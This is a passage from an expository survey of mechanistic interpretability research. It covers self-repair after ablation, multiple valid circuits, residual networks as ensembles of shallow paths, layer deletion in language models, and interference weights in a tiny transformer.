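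The circuit did lead to a correct prediction about new inputs. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model ranked the wrong name, "John", above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" once more instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do on them.

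### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a larger model and another task. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then compared two measures of the layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is the change in that logit after the ablation, including the effects of any changes in later layers.

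On most prompts and at most layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. It should be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. In the team's examples, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer after they removed an earlier attention layer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They also found a second kind of compensation in the late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the top answer. The MLPs lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that answer was removed.

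At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in the changes after ablation. This 92% is not the share of the logit that was restored.

The model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary to produce this protection against damage, though it might still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues were puzzled that training would produce it, since such damage never occurs in normal use. They conjectured that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network and so rewards robustness, but they didn't test this.

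### Repair of single heads, and its causes

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed entire layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads while models processed ordinary text. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens of its training data, and they repeated the measurements on other models. They defined

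self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the correct token's logit even rose after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda conclude that no rule such as "late heads recover 70%" holds, and that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

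One cause involves no other head or neuron. Before the unembedding, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the length of the vector. A head that agrees with the rest of the network makes this vector longer. Removing the head shortens it, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and the network scales up everything that remains. If the ablation affects nothing else, then

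Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head's contribution is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Then Δlogit = 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale restores more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this as a rough indication. The effect also depends on how the head is ablated. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, S fell in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and in all cases when they replaced it with zeros.

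Another cause is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In over 40% of cases in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of a chosen head's direct effect. But which neurons compensate depends on the prompt. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens, so a fixed list of backup neurons would be of little use.

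Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many heads can do the same job and each layer reduces whatever error remains in the current guess. If the first capable head were missing, the job would still be undone when a later one ran, so the later one would do it. As evidence, the backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text when nothing is missing, and they start copying names in the original task if they receive the input that the name movers normally get. But heads that continue repeated sequences don't seem to have backups. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be only a side effect of ablation, which can put a network into states that no input would produce.

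Newer results also suggest that self-repair depends on the model and the task. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training on the name task steadily increased the self-repair of one name mover, until the pattern abruptly changed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one after another. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less. By the tenth removal, those heads were barely lowering it at all, so this source of repair can run out.

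Searches for a backup circuit don't always find one. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how models represent whether something is alive. The researchers removed the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran the same search on the rest of the network, but found no strong, compact replacement. They note that this doesn't rule out a replacement spread over many more connections.

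### What an ablation score measures

In this constructed example, three heads each add 2 to the correct answer's logit. A backup adds nothing while all three are present and 1.4 if any is missing.

| Parts removed | Logit remaining | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| One head | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| The backup | 6 | 0 |
| One head and the backup | 4 | 2 |
| All three heads | 1.4 | 4.6 |

Ablation gives a score of 0.6 to a head that contributed 2. The three heads' individual scores add up to 1.8, but removing all three together lowers the correct answer's logit by 4.6. If the runner-up has a logit of 5, the model still answers correctly after losing any one head or the backup alone, but fails after losing a head and the backup together. As with the elephant classifier, testing the parts one at a time would suggest that none is necessary.

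The direct contribution of 2 and the drop of 0.6 are both correct, but the first describes the intact network and the second describes the effect of damaging it. A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model needs to know the drop, and a small drop after a large removal suggests that the model can still get the knowledge another way. Someone explaining why the model gave an answer needs the direct contribution, although that can also mislead, as in the anti-erasure example, where the head adds 1 and only 0.3 of it remains.

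Rushing and Nanda think this does limited damage to circuit research. Researchers usually need to know only whether a part belongs in the circuit, and a few parts matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate of a part's importance seldom changes which parts they include. This is less reassuring for a network with many overlapping heuristics, where many parts are close to the cut-off. In the example above, a cut-off of 1 would exclude all three heads from the circuit.

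Removing parts in combination reveals some effects that removing them one at a time misses. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scores a part by how much its ablation effect grows after a chosen set of other parts is removed. In the example, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 1.4 once a head is missing, so the method finds it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) requires every set of parts that includes the important ones to be enough to produce the output. This catches cases where supposedly unimportant parts cancel out. If one neuron adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either alone shifts it. The number of combinations doubles with each additional part, so only small groups can be checked in full.

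The right test also depends on how the parts combine. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes AND gates, where every input is needed, OR gates, where any one is enough, and ADDER gates, where each input contributes its share. Researchers can test a part by noising, which disrupts it in a normal run, or by denoising, which restores it in a disrupted run. Noising one input of an OR gate misses it because the other input is still enough, while denoising finds it because restoring one input brings the answer back. The reverse is true for AND gates, and both methods find the inputs of ADDER gates. The paper also proves that the smallest fully faithful circuit needs only one connection from each OR gate, so a search for such a circuit will leave out redundant parts.

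The measured effect of removing a part also depends on the value that replaces its activity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary choice, since a part's neutral state may be some other value. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero led to the opposite conclusion from replacing their activity with values from other inputs. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the common methods as different doses of one intervention, and the size of the dose depends on the data. It also notes that the usual measure of direct effect becomes less reliable further from the output. This biases the search for backups toward late layers, which would explain why every known backup is in one.

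### Several circuits and several algorithms

When a network adds up many contributions, different circuits can explain the same answer. Suppose ten parts each add 0.5 to the right answer's score, and the runner-up's score is 2.8. Any six parts add up to 3.0, which is enough to beat the runner-up, while five add up to only 2.5. Six parts can be chosen from ten in 210 ways, so there are 210 smallest circuits, all equally faithful if faithfulness is measured by whether the answer is right.

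*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. As a network grows, the number of possible circuits grows much faster, so many of them must add up to nearly the same output. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, the small differences between these outputs don't change the answer. This is an existence proof, so it doesn't show how often researchers will come across such circuits in practice.

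Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the alternative explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The team ran every possible circuit by itself and found 85 that made no errors. They then counted the ways to assign each neuron a logic gate that fitted its activity, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

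XOR also has many possible algorithms. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Méloux and colleagues searched a network for matches to two candidate algorithms and found that both fitted perfectly, with a total of 159 mappings. The theorem that Sutter and colleagues later proved relies on unrestricted mappings, but the circuit search by Méloux and colleagues didn't need them, because each gate corresponded to one neuron.

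The problem grew with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, even though the team left out many of the larger circuits. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, but adding gates beyond four did not clearly reduce it further. This suggests that a network with little spare capacity allows fewer explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

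These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models might behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why. The evidence from language models is mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in models from three families, using natural-language questions. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel. If so, some of the alternative circuits would be real parts of the computation.

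### Whether an explanation must be unique

Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that accepts several explanations if each one predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. Those who want a single explanation need stricter criteria. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the options to one in these experiments, and the team doubts that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an otherwise valid explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of a network's states and to justify every part it leaves out, or testing it against several criteria at once.

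In the example with ten parts, describing how the parts combine removes the ambiguity. "Ten parts each add 0.5, and the answer needs at least six of them" is much shorter than a list of 210 circuits, and it predicts the effect of removing any of the parts. Each six-part circuit, taken as the whole explanation, wrongly implies that losing one of its parts would change the answer. Describing the combination doesn't help with XOR, where the competing explanations differ on what the neurons compute. A real network with self-repair would also need a more complicated description, because its contributions change when parts are missing.

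The pragmatic position also makes safety claims harder to support, since explanations that agree on every tested input may differ on others. Suppose an auditor finds a circuit that reproduces 95% of a model's loan decisions and contains no part that responds to the applicant's nationality. This shows that the model could reach those decisions without using nationality, but the model may still use it, because another equally faithful circuit might include a part that responds to it. Changing the nationality in the application and running the full model would give better evidence, though only about the applications the auditor tries.

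## Residual networks described as collections of many short paths

When a network has many similar parts, it may be easier to describe them as a group than to explain each one. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) did this for image classifiers called residual networks in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. A residual network is a stack of blocks that each add their output to their input, as the layers of a transformer do. Data can therefore pass through a block or skip it, which creates many paths through the network. Veit and colleagues describe these paths as behaving like an ensemble, a group of networks that vote on the answer or average their outputs.

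### From blocks to paths

Let y₀ be the input and fᵢ the function that block i computes. Then

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁).

For three blocks, repeated substitution gives

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))).

The input y₀ appears eight times on the right, once for each path. One path skips every block, one goes through all three, and the other six go through one or two. A path can enter or skip each block, so every additional block doubles the number of paths, and n blocks give 2ⁿ.

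The main network in the study had 110 layers in 54 blocks, and so about 18 quadrillion paths. The share of paths that go through exactly k blocks is

C(54, k) / 2⁵⁴,

where C(54, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from 54. This is the binomial distribution, which also gives the chance of k heads in 54 coin tosses. The average path goes through 27 blocks, and more than 95% go through between 19 and 35. Only one goes through all 54.

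Deleting a block breaks every path that enters it, which is half of them. Long paths suffer most. If d of the n blocks are missing, the fraction of paths of length x that remains is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x).

Deleting one of n blocks leaves a fraction 1 − x/n of the paths of length x. With 54 blocks, 91% of the paths of length 5 survive, but only half of those of length 27. VGG, an older design without skip connections, has only one path through its layers, so deleting any layer breaks it.

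### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, using networks that had not been trained to withstand damage. Deleting any one layer of a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting any one block of the residual network made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where the effect was modest. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, gave similar results.

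The error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks at random. With ten blocks missing, it was around 20%, compared with about 6% for the intact network. Deleting ten blocks left 2⁴⁴ paths, roughly a thousandth of the original number (the paper gives a millionth, which seems to be a slip). With 20 blocks missing, performance dropped severely. The error also rose smoothly as they swapped more pairs of blocks, although swapping creates paths that the network never used in training.

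They then measured which paths matter during training, when a network adjusts its weights according to the gradient, a measure of how small changes affect its error. They sampled paths of each length and found that the gradient reaching the input along a path fell roughly exponentially with the path's length. After multiplying by the number of paths of each length, they found that almost all the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths.

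To check this, they retrained the network using 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of images, which gives an average path length of 11.5. The error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Long paths therefore seem unnecessary for training, but this doesn't show how much they contribute to the trained network's output, because the gradient measurements concern learning.

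### What a count of paths explains

The distribution of path lengths depends only on the number of blocks. A 54-block network that recognises dogs has the same distribution as one that recognises tumours or one with random weights. The description is therefore very short, but it can't predict any of a network's answers or identify what any path computes.

The many-paths description predicts how a trained network responds to damage on average, given the further assumption that the paths can be useful without one another. It gives safety researchers a reason to doubt that deleting one layer will remove a dangerous capability, though it doesn't show which capabilities would survive. Every block lies on exactly half of the paths, so the path count suggests that all blocks matter equally, but the blocks that reduce resolution matter more than the others.

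### Shared weights and interacting paths

Ordinary ensembles consist of separate networks, but the paths in a residual network share blocks and are trained together. Veit and colleagues acknowledge that residual networks aren't strict ensembles. In a forum discussion of *The residual expansion*, a commenter objected that if two paths overlap, ablating one can change the value the other computes.

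Another problem is that the blocks are non-linear. Suppose y₀ = 1, the first block adds 3, and the second block squares its input. The second block receives 4 and outputs 16. If it processed the two paths separately, it would output 1² and 3², which total 10. The other 6 comes from the interaction between the paths and can't be assigned to either one alone. So the eight appearances of y₀ in the formula above don't correspond to eight quantities that add up to the output, as they would if every block were linear.

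Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derived an expansion that includes the interactions. They multiply each block's output by a number λ, which gives

output = z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z) + terms in λ³ and higher,

where z is the input, Fᵢ is what block i computes, and the second sum covers all pairs with i before j. The derivative Fⱼ′(z) measures how strongly block j responds to a small change in its input. In the example, the derivative of squaring at 1 is 2, so the second-order term is 2 × 3 = 6, the missing amount.

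Dherin and Munn consider this a proof of the ensemble view, with one group of members for each power of λ. But a second-order member is no longer one block applied to another's output, and they concede that the higher orders are much harder to interpret. Also, an ordinary residual network has λ = 1, so the first few orders may not approximate it well.

### Refinement as a rival reading

The ensemble view does not explain how a block can still work when its input has changed. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposes that successive blocks refine estimates of the same features. On this account, deleting a block gives the next one a rougher estimate than it would normally receive, which it can still improve. This applies within a stage, a group of blocks between two changes in the dimensions of the data, because each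 new stage begins a new level of representation.

Let aₖ be the estimate of a feature after block k, and A the value the estimates approach. Greff and colleagues require the error, aₖ − A, to average zero over all inputs at every block. Each block therefore adds zero on average, although it may add a lot on any one image. They tested this on a 50-layer residual network with 5,000 images. The average error was close to zero in three of the four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block, but the fourth stage systematically underestimated the values. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence if the stage's own final output served as A, since even a random walk gets closer to its own endpoint.

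The reordering experiment also fits this view. Veit and colleagues could swap only blocks with matching dimensions, so every swap stayed within a stage, where Greff and colleagues would expect blocks to be partly interchangeable.

A researcher could interpret a block's output by itself if it is a vote in an ensemble, but would also need the current estimate if the output is a correction to that estimate. Patrawala and colleagues found that layers in many language models partly cancel the previous layer's output, which fits the correction reading better.

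### Exact paths in attention-only transformers

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, avoided the non-linear interactions by studying small transformers without MLPs and setting layer normalisation aside. An attention head has a pattern, which determines how much it takes from each earlier token, and a fixed matrix, which determines what it writes. The pattern depends non-linearly on the prompt, but once it is held fixed, the rest of the head is linear and the model's output is the sum of the paths' contributions.

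For a two-layer model, let E be the embedding, U the unembedding, and H₁ and H₂ the combined effect of the heads in each layer. Then

logits = U(1 + H₂)(1 + H₁)E = UE + UH₁E + UH₂E + UH₂H₁E.

The first term is the direct path from the current token to the prediction, which can make "Obama" more likely after "Barack". The next two terms are the contributions of single heads. In the last term, a second-layer head moves information that a first-layer head has already moved. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the pair acts as one head that attends two tokens back.

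Researchers can examine the content of these paths, unlike the anonymous paths counted by Veit and colleagues. In a one-layer model, they can write out every path. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, because at each layer a path can either skip the layer or go through any one of its heads. A model with L layers of h heads has (1 + h)ᴸ paths. Two layers of 12 heads give 169 paths, of which 144 go through two heads. An attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the dimensions of GPT-2 small, would have 9,504 paths through two heads, 380,160 through three, and more than 23 trillion in total.

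To check whether many small effects from the pairs added up, Elhage and colleagues measured all the pairs together. They recorded the attention patterns, reran the model with those patterns but without the composed paths, and compared the losses. In their two-layer model the pairs made little difference to the loss, though the researchers suspect pairs matter more in larger models.

This test can't detect heads that affect one another's attention patterns, because it freezes the patterns. The same two-layer model contains induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Their attention patterns depend on a first-layer head that attends to the previous token. Explaining this dependence requires a second expansion, for the attention patterns. In 2023 the team corrected a software error in its diagram of these connections. The corrected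 version showed more composition, including another first-layer head that two of the induction heads rely on.

### Skipping and swapping layers in language models

Researchers have since repeated the deletion experiments on language models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other layer had an almost imperceptible effect. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models generally kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy, but interfering with the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them.

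Lad and colleagues attribute this robustness to ensembles of shallow subnetworks, and cite self-repair as further evidence of parallel paths. They don't think the whole model works as an ensemble, though. They propose four stages: early layers combine tokens into words and names, the next layers build features, an ensemble then turns these features into predictions, and the last layers remove unsuitable predictions.

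Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten maths problems, and measured how the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what the layers after it computed. But the second-half layers were about as important as the earlier ones for predicting the next token, so they aren't redundant. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half refines the current prediction. They also found some pairs of layers, sometimes far apart, in which the later layer clearly builds on the earlier one.

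The readings can also be compared by how a model's loss, its average prediction error, depends on depth. If ℓ layers make independent errors of similar size, the variance of their average falls as 1/ℓ. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted results from about 200 Chinchilla models and found that the part of the loss due to limited depth fell as 1/ℓ to the power 1.2 ± 0.3. Smooth step-by-step refinement can also produce this curve, but the updates from neighbouring layers were only weakly correlated, which counts against a smooth process. Liu and colleagues therefore favour averaging for most layers, excluding the first and last, which change the residual stream much more. Averaging is compatible with the proposal by Greff and colleagues, since noisy estimates of one quantity don't have to improve smoothly.

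None of this makes layers interchangeable. The formula for surviving paths depends on how many blocks are missing, regardless of which ones. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, after removing different layers from Qwen3-8B, a model with 36 layers:

| Layers removed | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 17 | 2.5% |
| 6 | 73.9% |
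| 15, 17 and 20 | 10.2% |
| 28, 31 and 32 | 48.1% |

Garcia chose the two sets of three layers using different tests of redundancy. For the first set, he swapped pairs of layers, and for the second, he copied one layer's weights into another's place, looking each time for pairs where this hardly changed the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing either set did almost the same damage, at 40.3% and 39.1%. Removing several layers together can also do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Removing layers 5, 13 and 15 from GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by 22.3%, while their individual effects add up to 17%.

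The spacing of the missing layers can also matter. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports skipping eight layers of LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by diffusion. The model kept 94% of its accuracy on school maths problems when the method avoided skipping consecutive layers, and 40% when it allowed this. Garcia found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B, where removing five layers from one cluster raised perplexity by 45.4% and removing a more widely spaced set raised it by 55.1%.

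## A one-layer transformer written out weight by weight

Elhage and colleagues could write small transformers as sums of readable paths because those models had no MLPs. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic did something similar for a one-layer transformer with an MLP. They wrote out every direct connection between the parts they could interpret and measured how much each one matters. The initial explanation is almost complete but far too long, so its usefulness depends on how much of it a reader can ignore.

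### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million virtual weights

The model has 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The team trained it on English text and code, without layer normalisation, so that every path between two units is a fixed product of matrices. A virtual weight is the direct linear effect of one unit on another, obtained by multiplying out the matrices between them. From the current token i to the logit of a possible next token j, it is

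wᵢⱼ = eᵢ · uⱼ,

where eᵢ is the vector that token i puts into the residual stream and uⱼ is token j's column of the unembedding.

The team replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features. The other units are the 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary, the 1,024 positions in the text and the 4,096 logits. Tokens and positions together make 5,120 possible inputs, and the model has four attention heads, which gives six families of virtual weights:

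| From | To | Calculation | Millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current token or position | Logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Current token or position | Features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Features | Logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Attended tokens or positions | Logits | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Attended tokens or positions | Features | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Pairs of tokens or positions | Attention scores | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 |

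There are about 331 million virtual weights in total, more than 100 times the number of parameters. They reproduce the model exactly only because the team adds back the transcoder's error at every token. The team computes that error by running the original MLP, so the virtual weights don't explain it.

### Why a narrow residual stream creates interference weights

The 16.8 million virtual weights from tokens to logits all depend on the 2.1 million numbers in the embedding and unembedding matrices, so training can't set each weight separately. Changing a token's vector to strengthen one useful connection also changes that token's connections to other outputs.

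Olah, Turner and Conerly studied this in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), using small networks that compress features through a narrow layer and then recover them. In one setup, the features were arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon. If five features share a plane in this way, each with a vector of length 1, the virtual weight from a feature to its own output is 1. The weight to each neighbour's output is cos 72° = 0.31, and the weight to each of the other two outputs is cos 144° = −0.81. Only the five virtual weights that connect a feature to its own output, out of 25 in total, do the intended job.

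A bias of −0.31 keeps the other 20 from affecting the output when only one feature is active, because the network sets negative outputs to zero. If features 1 and 3 are both fully active, output 2 receives 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31 even though feature 2 is off. Outputs 1 and 3 each receive 1 − 0.81 − 0.31, which is negative, so the network outputs zero for both. These errors add little to the average error if the features seldom occur together.

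The 20 unwanted connections are interference weights. Olah and colleagues discuss two ways to define interference. The first is the difference between a weight and the value it would ideally have without the squeeze, so one weight can be partly real and partly interference. The second counts a whole weight as interference if removing it doesn't increase the loss. Turner and colleagues use the second definition. The choice can matter even in a toy model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that one scoring method was best at finding the weights the designers had built in, while another gave the cleanest results when judged by the loss after filtering.

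In a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, Olah and colleagues found that real and interference weights overlapped in size, so interference can't be removed just by deleting small weights. In a simpler toy model, the researchers could tell the two kinds apart by training it twice from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

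### Completing ACETYLCHOLINE

The training text for the one-layer transformer includes paper titles in capitals, and the model can complete the neurotransmitter name ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". Three paths contribute to the logits: a direct path from the current token and its position, a path through attention and a path through the MLP. The direct path scores " Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". "E" has the highest logit overall because it is the only continuation that all three paths score fairly highly, much like "Italy" in factual recall.

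The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the weight affects a prediction there, it makes the prediction worse. A researcher who looked only at the largest weights would report this one as the model's main rule for "IN".

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways, both in nats. A model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token, so a rise of 0.01 nats means p fell by about 1%.

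Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the output probabilities, whether good or bad. It is a second-order estimate of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight w that leads to the logit of token j,

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where s is the activity of the source (1 or 0 for the current token) and pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to token j. A weight of 2 towards a token with probability 0.0001 scores about 0.0002 when its source is active. A weight of 0.5 towards a token with probability 0.3 scores 0.026, or 130 times as much, although the weight is a quarter of the size. For weights that lead to features or attention scores, the team first calculated the change there and then its effect on the logits.

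Helpfulness is the average change in loss when a weight is ablated, so it is positive if the weight improves the predictions. On one token, ablating a weight towards logit j changes the loss by

ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))), plus sw if j is the correct token.

For the weight of 0.5 in the example, this is +0.37 when token j is correct and −0.13 when it isn't, so the weight is helpful overall if token j is correct more than about 25% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it can take a billion tokens to tell whether one weight is helpful overall. The team could calculate effectiveness for all 331 million weights, but measured helpfulness mostly on samples.

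The "utions" weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. Sorting isn't always necessary. For example, one feature for Chinese text has large, helpful weights towards the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Sorting also doesn't always remove the interference. For a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, it moves some puzzling Arabic-script tokens down the list but leaves harmful weights among the helpful ones.

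Some weights can only be understood together. One feature is strongly active only on newlines, mostly in blocks of code, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Positions also affect the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Earlier code tokens switch the feature on through attention. Spaces and other whitespace receive a similar signal, but strong negative weights from those tokens keep the feature mostly off. These negative weights rank near the top by effectiveness, but a list of the largest positive weights would omit them.

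### The size of the long tail

The team then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

With 99% removed, the list is about as long as the original set of parameters, and the model performs much worse.

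The team measured the helpfulness of a random sample of 7,765 weights to find out whether a better order of removal could shorten the list. Average helpfulness was positive for 47.6% of them. Tens of percent of the sample had positive helpfulness that was statistically distinguishable from zero, which corresponds to tens of millions of weights in the whole model. Keeping every helpful weight would therefore produce a list many times longer than the original parameters.

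The team added up the positive helpfulness in the sample and estimated that 2.43% of all weights (about 8 million) account for 90% of it, and 13.6% (about 45 million) account for 99%. These estimates assume that the effect of removing many weights equals the sum of the effects of removing each one.

Someone who wants to know how the model makes its typical predictions can cut the tail and lose little, but someone looking for rare behaviour may lose a lot. Suppose a weight improves the loss by 5 nats on one token in a million. Its average helpfulness is 0.000005 nats, so removing 2,000 such weights, each important in a different rare situation, would raise the average loss by only 0.01 nats. If one of those situations is a trigger phrase for dangerous behaviour, the removed weights would include the one a safety auditor needs to find.

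Both scores also depend on the text used to measure them. The "utions" weight is harmful on the training data and has little effect there, but it remains in the model and could change the answer on an unusual enough prompt. A shortened list can therefore support claims about average behavior on text like the training data, but not a worst-case guarantee. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. They think researchers can probably ignore these weights when studying a model's alignment, but they aren't fully convinced.

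Scaling is another obstacle, because a model with 10 million features has 100 trillion possible pairs, far too many to ablate one by one. Avoiding interference weights was a major reason Anthropic's researchers turned to attribution graphs, each of which covers a single prompt.

### Whether other units would give a shorter list

Turner and colleagues think the list is long mainly because of the units they chose, their basis. Suppose 500 French word endings each make 1,000 other French tokens more likely. With tokens as the units, this takes 500,000 virtual weights, and all of them may be helpful. With an intermediate unit for "French", it takes only 1,500, with 500 going into the unit and 1,000 coming out. A better score for individual weights wouldn't provide this reduction, and the team doubts that any score would shorten the list much.

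*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) offers some support for grouping. When features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that interference between them strengthens the correct signal instead of adding noise. This might explain some of the many slightly helpful weights, though nobody has shown that it does. The better basis is still a conjecture, and researchers have approached it in two ways.

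### Training with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to be sparse from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still worked when everything else was frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with a similar loss.

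The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (neurons and similar small units) and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Another circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text to determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. They confirmed this in the full model, and long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. The list of 331 million virtual weights has not yet led to a successful prediction of this kind about unfamiliar inputs.

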